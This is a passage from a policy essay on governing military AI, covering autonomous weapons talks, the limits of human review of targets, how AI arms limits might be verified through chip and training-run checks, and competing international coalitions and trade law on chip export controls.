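Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi for a separate meeting in Shenzhen. The three declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised to discuss nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had expired in February. Trump wants a new treaty that includes China, but China has little reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). AI could raise a similar problem, because a country that is behind may see a cap as a way to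 keep it behind.

### What "a human involved" would require

A commander who approves machine-chosen targets is involved, but may not be deciding much. One person working without a break would have had 86 seconds to review each of the roughly 1,000 targets from Maven's first day in the Iran war. Ten officers on duty at all times would have had about 14 minutes per target.

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that officers in Gaza had often spent about 20 seconds on each person a system called Lavender had marked as a militant. His sources said they mostly checked that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time. The Israeli military disputed this account and said its analysts examined each target independently.

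Suppose a system is wrong about 100 of 1,000 targets and reviewers catch half of the mistakes. An army that strikes the rest would hit 50 wrong targets, all with human approval. A useful rule would give reviewers enough time, evidence that doesn't come from the model, and the freedom to refuse. An army could test its reviews by counting rejections. If a system is wrong 10 percent of the time and officers reject only 1 percent of its targets, they are missing at least 90 percent of the errors.

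Missile defense leaves no time for this kind of review. A missile flying 5 meters above the sea comes over the horizon about 28 kilometers from a ship whose radar is 20 meters up. At 800 meters a second, it arrives 35 seconds later. Navies therefore let crews switch on an automatic mode in advance, supervise it, and switch it off. The Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons exempted supervised defenses like this from the special review it required for others.

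Even a human who makes the final decision can fail under this pressure. In 2003, American Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew had very little time to question that.

An officer who sends out a swarm of drones to attack any radar in a large area has also switched on an automatic weapon. But the ship's defense works for a short time, in a small space, against objects that are almost certainly missiles. Based on this difference, the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed limits on the types of target an autonomous weapon may attack and on the area and length of time in which it may operate. These limits are much more precise than "a human involved," and a commander can follow them without approving each shot.

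Rules on human approval are even harder to write for cyber operations. Software that disconnects an infected computer within milliseconds needs no human approval, because the harm is small and easy to undo. Software that traces an attack and disables the computers it came from could do much more damage. Attackers often work through machines they have hijacked, so an automatic counterattack might shut down a hospital in a third country. An army could allow automatic action inside its own networks and require approval for anything outside them. But a response can consist of thousands of small steps, none of which would count as a major military action.

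Under Bessent's second wording, all three practices would probably remain legal, because a human approves the targets or switches on the missile defense, and no single step of the cyber response is major. The understanding would forbid more extreme acts, such as letting an AI system begin a large attack by itself. That is worth forbidding, but probably neither government was planning it.

### Declarations, votes and the Geneva talks

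Other governments have been trying to write broader rules for years. In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Under it, armed forces should test their systems throughout their use, train the people who operate them, have senior officials oversee the most dangerous applications, and be able to shut down a system that behaves unexpectedly. The first version, in February, included human control over nuclear weapons, but the final version in November did not. The declaration has no legal force. By late 2024, 58 countries had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not.

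The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits called REAIM, for responsible AI in the military domain. Support from the two leading powers has declined at each one:

| REAIM summit | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

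About 60 countries supported each of the first two documents, but only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit supported its document. China declined to endorse the Seoul document, which included human control over nuclear weapons. Two months later in Lima, it accepted the same principle, so it probably objected to something else in the text or to the forum.

The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to four. Russia and India voted against it, China abstained, and the United States voted in favor. Two years later the United States joined Russia in voting against a similar resolution. These resolutions express the opinion of most governments but don't bind any of them.

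The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and mines. Its members last banned a weapon in 1995, when they prohibited lasers designed to blind people. Since 2014, they have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human decisions.

Definitions have been one obstacle to agreement. In 2018 China supported banning a very narrowly defined category of weapons. A weapon would qualify only if, among other things, nobody could switch it off once it had started and it could learn on its own in ways that exceeded human expectations. Hardly any army wants a weapon like that, so China could support the ban without giving up any drones it was likely to build.

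At the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, more than 100 countries wanted new law. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led an effort to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report. But all 128 members have to agree, and Russia objected. On November 21, the conference settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks will continue until 2028. Those accounts emphasize Russia's part, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to both Russian and American opposition.

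The countries that want a treaty could write one elsewhere, as others did with antipersonnel mines. More than 160 countries joined the 1997 mine treaty, and it made the weapon disreputable, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A ban that binds only one side of a rivalry is hard to maintain once that side expects a war. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the mine treaty in 2025 and 2026 because they feared a Russian invasion.

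### Why inspection is so difficult

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why countries spend so much on arms when both sides could save money by agreeing to have fewer. They argue that inspections must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that they help the other side win a war. If no form of inspection does both, the two governments won't reach an agreement, even if both would keep it.

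In the example with *A* = 2 and *C* = 3, inspectors need a one-in-three chance of catching a cheat. If the inspections that achieve this also reveal secrets worth 3 to the inspected state, the agreement leaves that state worse off than no deal, because it gains 2 and loses 3. A technique that gives the same chance of detection but exposes secrets worth only 1 would make the agreement possible again.

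After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors looking for banned weapons in Iraq needed access to the security services that might be hiding them, but the same services protected Saddam Hussein. In December 1998, American and British aircraft bombed many security sites. The next month, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam's guards. Saddam therefore had a reason to obstruct inspectors even where he had no banned weapons to hide.

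Coe and Vaynman also examine the arms races between the world wars and during the Cold War. Together with Iraq's, these account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries, but they are only three cases. A government may also refuse a deal simply because it expects to win the race.

Military AI makes the problem worse. A drone that needs permission to fire can have the same body, camera and warhead as one that doesn't. The difference may be a few lines of software, which an army could change the day after an inspection. Inspectors would have to read the code to tell the two drones apart. They might also learn which shapes the drone recognizes as a tank, which would show their own army how to disguise its tanks.

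Inspecting the model itself is riskier than inspecting a missile, because an inspector could copy the model's weights and leave with the whole capability. Fujimoto and Benz add that nobody can yet read a model's internal workings well enough to produce evidence that experts on both sides would accept.

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that arms control is hardest when a technology is widespread in the economy and its military and civilian versions look alike. AI has both features. Drawing on Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, Fujimoto and Benz write that AI also differs from nuclear weapons because private companies do most of the development and models can change a great deal during negotiations.

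### What inspectors could check

| Subject | How to check it | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centers | Satellite images, power and cooling equipment | What the chips are doing |
| Chip locations | Time that a chip takes to answer a signal | Chips outside the system |
| Large training runs | Records from randomly chosen chips | Small runs and undeclared chips |
| Incidents | Reports through the new channel, compared with intelligence | Failures with no effect outside a military network |
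| Testing procedures | Exchanges of methods, observers at tests | Whether the army uses the model it tested |
| Human approval of strikes | Sealed logs, if both sides allowed access | Almost everything, without that access |

Large data centers are the easiest to check, because satellite images can reveal their size, as they did for Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. A country could cheat by spreading the roughly 20,000 chips needed to train a frontier model across 20 buildings that each use a little over one megawatt. These would be much harder to notice, but connecting them would make training slower and more expensive.

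A server can check a chip's location by timing its reply to a request. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond through optical fiber, so a chip whose reply arrives within five milliseconds of the request can be no more than 500 kilometers away. The Chip Security Act would require location checks for American chip exports, but an arms agreement would also have to cover Huawei's chips.

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, proposes a way to check training runs. Each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model weights it was working on. The developer would declare its training runs, and inspectors would collect the records from a random sample of chips. They would then repeat short stretches of the declared training to see whether it produced the same fingerprints. The fingerprints don't reveal the weights,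 and a trusted facility could repeat the training, so inspectors would learn little that they could copy.

Inspectors could detect a large secret training run by checking a small sample of chips. If a country declared a million chips and secretly used 20,000 of them for a forbidden run, inspectors who checked 150 chips at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20,000. But a developer can adapt an existing model for military use with far fewer chips. If the forbidden work used only eight, checking 150 would give inspectors about a 0.1 percent chance of finding one, and they would have to check more than 300,000 to raise that chance to 95 percent.

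The method also depends on an accurate list of chips. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled, enough for many frontier training runs, and these could be missing from any list. Their owners have reason to hide them while the American controls remain in force. Export controls may slow China's AI, but smuggling leaves the US government knowing less about where China's chips are, which would make a later agreement harder to verify.

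Exchanging testing methods would expose fewer secrets. Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected the two governments to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. Each side could describe how it checks whether a model follows orders to stop, for example, without handing over the model. An observer could also record the tested model's fingerprint, but using it to check whether a military system contains the same model would require access to that system.

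A rule requiring human approval of strikes is the hardest to verify, because the damage looks the same whether an officer studied the target for an hour or a computer chose it. Armies could keep tamper-proof logs of who approved each strike and when, and open them to a joint commission after a serious incident. But the logs would reveal how an army finds targets and how quickly it works, so neither government is likely to share them with the other during a war.

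Fujimoto and Benz conclude that it may be too early for formal limits on AI, and suggest confidence-building measures, which reduce danger through openness instead of caps on weapons. The September incident channel is one such measure, and the Incidents at Sea Agreement is a model for making it more useful. The two governments could list the events that require a call, such as an AI agent breaking into the other side's networks or an autonomous aircraft crossing a border, and have the same officers meet every year to go through them. Neither side would gain much by cheating, so the arrangement would need little verification.

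Human control over nuclear launches is a similar case. Most leaders don't want a machine to start a nuclear war without them, so they have little temptation to break a pledge to keep humans in control. The exception is a leader who fears that a first strike would kill everyone authorized to respond. That fear was behind the Soviet "dead hand" system. Protecting command networks from cyberattacks would therefore make the pledge easier to keep.

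### A missile treaty and a germ treaty

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. They had destroyed 2,692 by 1991. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the longer-range SS-25, and the two looked almost the same in their canisters.

Fujimoto and Benz describe how experts measured neutrons to tell SS-20 missiles from SS-25s inside their canisters. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so the radiation along the canister followed a different pattern for each. Inspectors could identify the missile without opening the canister or learning how the warhead worked. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the instrument raised the chance of detection while exposing very little.

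The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. The treaty had removed an entire class of weapons, but it ended after one side apparently decided that having them again was worth the penalty.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. The Soviet Union helped draft it, signed it, and then secretly built the largest germ weapons program in history. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organization that also made vaccines and medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow admitted the truth only in 1992.

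Richard Nixon ended the American germ weapons program in 1969, partly because he thought such weapons had little military value. By that reasoning, a treaty without inspections was safe because cheating would gain nothing, but Soviet leaders evidently thought they had a good deal to gain from it.

From 1995 to 2001, diplomats tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft because it would not reliably catch cheats and could expose American biodefense work and companies' trade secrets. These two objections are the two sides of Coe and Vaynman's problem. They are hard to balance for germ laboratories because, like AI, the laboratories have both civilian and military uses, and the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon.

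Limits on most military AI would be hard to verify, as they are for germ laboratories, whereas missiles are easier to check. Very large training runs are the main exception, since they need thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and several weeks or months. A limit on them would be easier to verify than a ban on autonomous drones. But if a single run could produce the decisive advantage that supporters of racing expect, a country might cheat even if it had a good chance of getting caught.

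## A coalition of democracies or institutions that include China

The United States and China can deal with a few dangers between themselves, but AI also affects countries that build no frontier models and have little say in how others use them. Democracies could form a coalition that shares advanced chips among its members and admits other countries on conditions. Alternatively, all countries, including China, could join a single body.

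### Why a strong state might limit itself

The political scientist John Ikenberry asks in *After Victory* (2001) what a state should do when a major war leaves it much stronger than the others. It can dominate them, withdraw, or build institutions that limit its own power as well as theirs. Weaker states fear both domination and abandonment, so they have less reason to resist a strong state that accepts limits. In return, the strong state gets rules that will still favor it after its power declines.

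His best example is the United States after 1945. It put troops in Europe under a joint NATO command, consulted its allies, and joined a trade agreement, the GATT, that restricted its own tariffs. The attempt in 1919 failed because the Senate kept the United States out of the League of Nations, which Woodrow Wilson had championed.

The bargain works only if the leader is strong enough for others to value its restraint, and if it would lose a lot by leaving the institutions. Ikenberry also thinks democracies make the most credible leaders, because foreigners can follow their debates, lobby their politicians and see policy changes coming. China meets these conditions poorly, and the United States has met them less well since it began changing its chip rules several times a year.

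The earlier example of preventive war shows roughly how reliable such rules must be. The declining state attacked because it expected to get only 0.7 from a later prize worth 4. A rule that guaranteed it 1.4, twice what its strength could win, would remove its reason to attack. A rule entitling it to half the prize would work even if it saw a 46 percent chance that its rival would break the rule. Imperfect rules can therefore keep the peace, provided the strong state doesn't break them whenever the stakes are high.

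Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said at Davos in January 2026 that the story of the rules-based order had always been partly false, because the strongest countries exempted themselves when it suited them and enforced trade rules unevenly. He said countries like Canada went along because American power also provided open sea lanes and stable finance. He thinks that bargain is over, and wants middle powers to cooperate on AI so that they don't have to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers" (the giant cloud companies).

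Ikenberry could answer that Canada still did better under uneven rules than it would have done under none, which Carney more or less concedes. Applying the theory to China raises a more serious problem, because the order of 1945 reassured America's allies but not the Soviet Union, which stayed outside it and remained armed. Ikenberry's best case therefore shows how a coalition can hold together but offers much less evidence about how to reassure a rival it leaves out.

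### Amodei's coalition

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a coalition that would begin with like-minded democracies. Members would share chips and chipmaking machines freely and work together to keep them from adversaries. They would defend one another with AI-powered drones, cyberdefenses and shared intelligence, and could approve AI-designed drugs under common rules. In return, each member would have to test its frontier models for dangerous abilities and adopt safeguards against using AI for repression.

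Other countries could join once they met these standards. Amodei wants to keep increasing the benefits of joining and the drawbacks of staying out until, ideally, the whole world has joined. Critics who call it a plan for permanent division tend to overlook this. But Amodei doesn't promise members the models themselves, which belong mostly to American companies.

The proposal is weakest on enforcement. Every member would keep full authority over its own affairs, and Amodei describes no court, vote or procedure for expelling anyone. The obvious penalty is to cut off a member's supply of chips, but only a few countries could impose it. The Netherlands could stop selling lithography machines if the United States broke the coalition's rules, but it would do itself enormous harm. The strongest member would therefore be the hardest to hold to the rules, which is the problem Ikenberry wants institutions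 to solve.

The safeguards also apply only at home. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai point out that Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons only for domestic use, which they see as turning AI safety into a matter of America's own security. Amodei says democracies may need such weapons against an invader. That is a reasonable answer for Ukraine, but it gives a country outside the coalition no assurance about what members might do to it.

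### Bodies open to every country

UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the main universal proposal on November 23, 2026, at a summit in Barbados. He wants a framework with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Poorer countries would get help implementing it. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wants member states to develop the framework within a year. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade them to do so.

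The UN already has a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue. Neither can make binding law, and Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, sees no move at the UN toward a general AI treaty. He thinks this leaves an opening for China.

In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations at the conference there, probably the other 28 founders. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists eight later members and cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members have nearly half the world's population. The share is closer to 40 percent, and China accounts for more than two-fifths of those people.

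| | Amodei's coalition | Guterres's framework | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Democracies at first | All UN members | 37 countries, including China and Russia |
| Benefits | Chips, machines, joint defense | Help with testing, a proposed fund for poorer countries | Training, joint research, open-source models |
| Duties | Deny chips to adversaries, test models, reject AI repression | Safety measures, transparency, independent evaluation | Annual contributions, but no limits on AI so far |
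| Enforcement | Loss of access, with no set procedure | Independent oversight, with no stated powers | A council and a secretariat, but no court |
| Terms of entry | Meet the coalition's standards | None for UN members | Council approval, with no stated criteria |

WAICO's council decides by consensus where possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. Magliveras points out that the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so the organization could begin work with three members. He also thinks WAICO could eventually produce binding rules that influence the UN. Caixin Global (2026) describes WAICO as operating outside the UN system, although its founding agreement commits it to supporting the UN's work.

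### Whether a coalition would attract outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is an encouraging precedent. It began with 24 countries and the European Community, and required members to stop trading in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. In 1990 the members added a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. China joined in 1991, India joined in 1992, and eventually every country did. But joining Amodei's coalition would require China to change how it governs, which is a bigger demand than changing its refrigerators.

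For other countries, the choice depends partly on what they can get elsewhere:

gain from joining = value of the coalition's technology − value of the alternative − cost of the duties

Suppose the coalition's technology is worth 10 to a country and the duties of membership cost it 4, mostly in lost business with China. The country gains 4 by joining if its best alternative is worth 2, but loses 2 if that alternative is worth 8. Chips are closer to the first case because Huawei has put off selling its own abroad, while AI models are closer to the second because anyone can download a Chinese model that is only months behind the American ones. A coalition should therefore appeal most to countries that want to build large data centers, and much less to those that only want to use AI.

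The United Arab Emirates fits this reasoning. Its leading AI company, G42, said in late 2023 that it was phasing out Chinese hardware to protect its access to American chips, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it a few months later. The offer of chips led G42 to change suppliers but didn't make the country more democratic. In December 2025 the United States started Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains, with countries such as Japan and South Korea, and the Emirates and Qatar soon joined. In practice the United States chooses partners for their money, factories and minerals as much as for their politics.

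WAICO's membership gives some support to the fear of a Chinese bloc. Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia, Senegal and South Africa all joined, and all hold competitive elections. Three of them also face the extra American license requirement for advanced chips that took effect in November 2026. They had signed four months earlier, so the requirement can't explain why they joined, but it gives them another reason to keep a Chinese option open.

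Joining WAICO requires little of a country, however, and doesn't stop it from buying American chips. Vietnam joined despite its territorial disputes with China. Most members probably see WAICO as an easy way to get help rather than as an alliance. If an American coalition required countries to cut off China, they would have to choose between the two, and some might choose China. Nobody has yet tried Amodei's full plan, so there is no direct evidence of how many would.

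### Whether everyone can agree on anything useful

A rule that needs unanimous consent is hard to pass even when almost everybody likes it. If each of 193 governments had a 98 percent chance of accepting a text, and each decided independently, the chance that all would accept it would be 2 percent. For nine governments, it would be 83 percent. The calculation is crude because real governments influence one another, but it explains why diplomats remove anything that a determined minority dislikes, as they did at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

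The UN General Assembly could adopt strict rules for frontier models by a large majority, but the rules would achieve little if the United States and China ignored them.

Smaller groups also dilute their agreements. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization that includes most European countries, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. The treaty legally binds countries that ratify it, but it leaves out national defense. Negotiators also made trade-offs to reach consensus, according to ENSURED, a research project on global governance.

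President Emmanuel Macron presented the Paris Call, which had a still smaller group of signatories, on November 9, 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to develop a common way to evaluate frontier models and to share information about serious incidents. The companies also promised to be able to shut down models under their control. The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google or Meta. Two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders.

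The signatories of the Paris Call agreed to support outside testing only "where appropriate," and to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak. The Call was also not limited to democracies, since Bahrain, a monarchy that jails its critics, signed on the first day. Agreements can therefore be weak for reasons other than China's inclusion, because governments and companies that broadly agree on the danger still avoid promises they might regret.

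None of these agreements would do much about military AI. WAICO's founding agreement limits it to civilian uses, and the Paris Call doesn't mention armed forces. Guterres raised the subject at the Security Council on November 24. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he repeated his call for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and said only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

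The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 shows that a nearly universal agreement can impose real obligations. Almost every country has joined, and most members accept inspections. The treaty was possible because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, and it let five countries keep theirs. A similar AI treaty might allow only the United States and China to have the most capable systems. Those two governments might like that, but most others would resent it.

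### The American refusal

Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" meant to control or suppress AI and would not allow it, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı*. He called AI almost entirely good, with some bad elements that needed care. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, had already told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralized global governance of AI.

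Trump accepts talks with China. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, in the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, he called for cooperation on "super intelligence," though the account describes no specific mechanism.

His government also wants other countries to adopt American standards. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would put its best practices and values into AI models and "roll those out to the world," according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The US government therefore objects less to worldwide rules than to rules that would bind it. This approach is nearly the opposite of what Ikenberry advises. It may work while American technology is far ahead, but it gives other countries little reason to keep the rules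 once they have an alternative.

China's position is formally more welcoming. Xi has called for shared rules and standards, and any country can apply to join WAICO. But China proposed the organization, hosts its headquarters and is much larger than most of its other members. SESEC questions whether this openness will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese standards. WAICO covers only civilian AI, so membership does not restrict the Chinese military.

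### Chip controls as a test of trade law

People who want to govern AI through the rule of law can look at how well existing law handles chips. The GATT, part of World Trade Organization (WTO) law, generally requires members to treat one another equally and forbids most bans and licensing limits on exports. The American chip controls single out China and a few other countries for export restrictions, so they appear to break both rules. China filed a WTO complaint in December 2022.

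The American defense is Article XXI, which lets a country take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain situations. These include trade in arms, trade in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military, and "war or other emergency in international relations." The United States has long argued that the words "which it considers" leave the whole decision to the country that invokes the article.

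WTO panels have held that they can review trade restrictions that a country justifies on security grounds. In 2019 a panel ruled on Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory. It decided that a country may largely judge for itself what its security requires, but that a panel can check whether one of the situations listed in the WTO's security exception exists and whether the measure has a plausible connection to the security interest. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine was clearly an emergency.

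The United States lost on the same article in December 2022. Panels ruled that a worldwide glut of steel was not an emergency that could justify American tariffs. In a separate case, over a requirement to label goods from Hong Kong as made in China, the panel accepted that the United States had serious concerns about Hong Kong. But it found that relations hadn't broken down badly enough to count as an emergency, partly because the two sides still cooperated on many matters.

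By that standard, the United States would struggle to call its relations with China an emergency, since Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and their countries still trade on a huge scale. The provision on supplying a military seems to offer it a better argument, because Chinese military units have asked for restricted chips by name. But the controls also cover chips that ByteDance would use to recommend videos. A panel would have to decide how broadly to read "indirectly", which could cover almost any sale of a dual-use technology.

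No panel has ruled on the chip complaint, and a Chinese victory would probably change nothing. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of judges. A losing country can therefore keep a ruling from taking legal effect by appealing it, as the United States did with the steel and Hong Kong decisions. The process would be slow even with a working appeals body, since the steel ruling came more than four years after the tariffs. The usual penalty allows the winner to impose trade barriers of its own but does not compensate it for past losses.

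The WTO's dispute system has worked better before. In 2014 China lost a case over its limits on rare earth exports, which it had defended as conservation, and it dropped its quotas the next year. China justifies its newer rare earth controls on national security grounds, so it can now use the same exception as the United States.

Since 2020, some members, including China, the European Union and Canada, have agreed to use arbitrators as a substitute for the appeals body in disputes among themselves. In July 2025 the arbitrators ruled largely against China in a patent case that the European Union had brought. This arrangement is a small example of an institution that includes China and can rule against it, but it has no power over the chip controls because the United States hasn't joined.

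### What smaller states gain and lose

Denying technology to China would cost some members of a coalition more than others. ASML made roughly a third of its sales in China in 2025, so tighter rules on lithography machines would cost the Netherlands far more than the United States, which makes no comparable machines. Malaysia's data centers would lose Chinese customers. Countries like these could ask for compensation, a guaranteed supply of chips or a vote on future controls. In his proposal, Amodei mentions free sharing of chips but no vote.

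Countries with no part of the supply chain have less to bargain with. A universal body at least lets them speak. Guterres says 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue in July had never taken part in any discussion of AI. Such countries can also raise problems that richer countries overlook, such as models that perform worse and less safely in African languages or Caribbean creoles.

Developing countries are still being offered little material help. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) reports that the Shanghai conference offered them 5,000 places in AI training. That would be fewer than 40 each for about 130 countries. The Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of chips, which would probably help more if they were funded.

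Equal rights under a treaty don't give a small country equal power to enforce them. Antigua and Barbuda beat the United States at the WTO in 2005 over American restrictions on online gambling. It later won permission to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, but the United States never resolved its complaint, and a country of fewer than 100,000 people could do little about that.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants protection that doesn't depend on winning a case. She said at the summit that an AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a model in an emergency. She would make this a condition of sale. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a company could refuse to sell there, but refusing would be harder if dozens of countries wrote the same condition into their contracts.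 Macron's suggestion that companies accept the Paris principles before they can sell in a market relies on the same kind of leverage, backed by a European market of about 450 million people.

Small states also have to worry that someone else will switch off a model they need, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026. A government that downloads a Chinese open-weight model doesn't face that risk, but it has no developer to call if the model goes wrong. To compete, a coalition would have to promise its members uninterrupted access and bind the United States to keep that promise.
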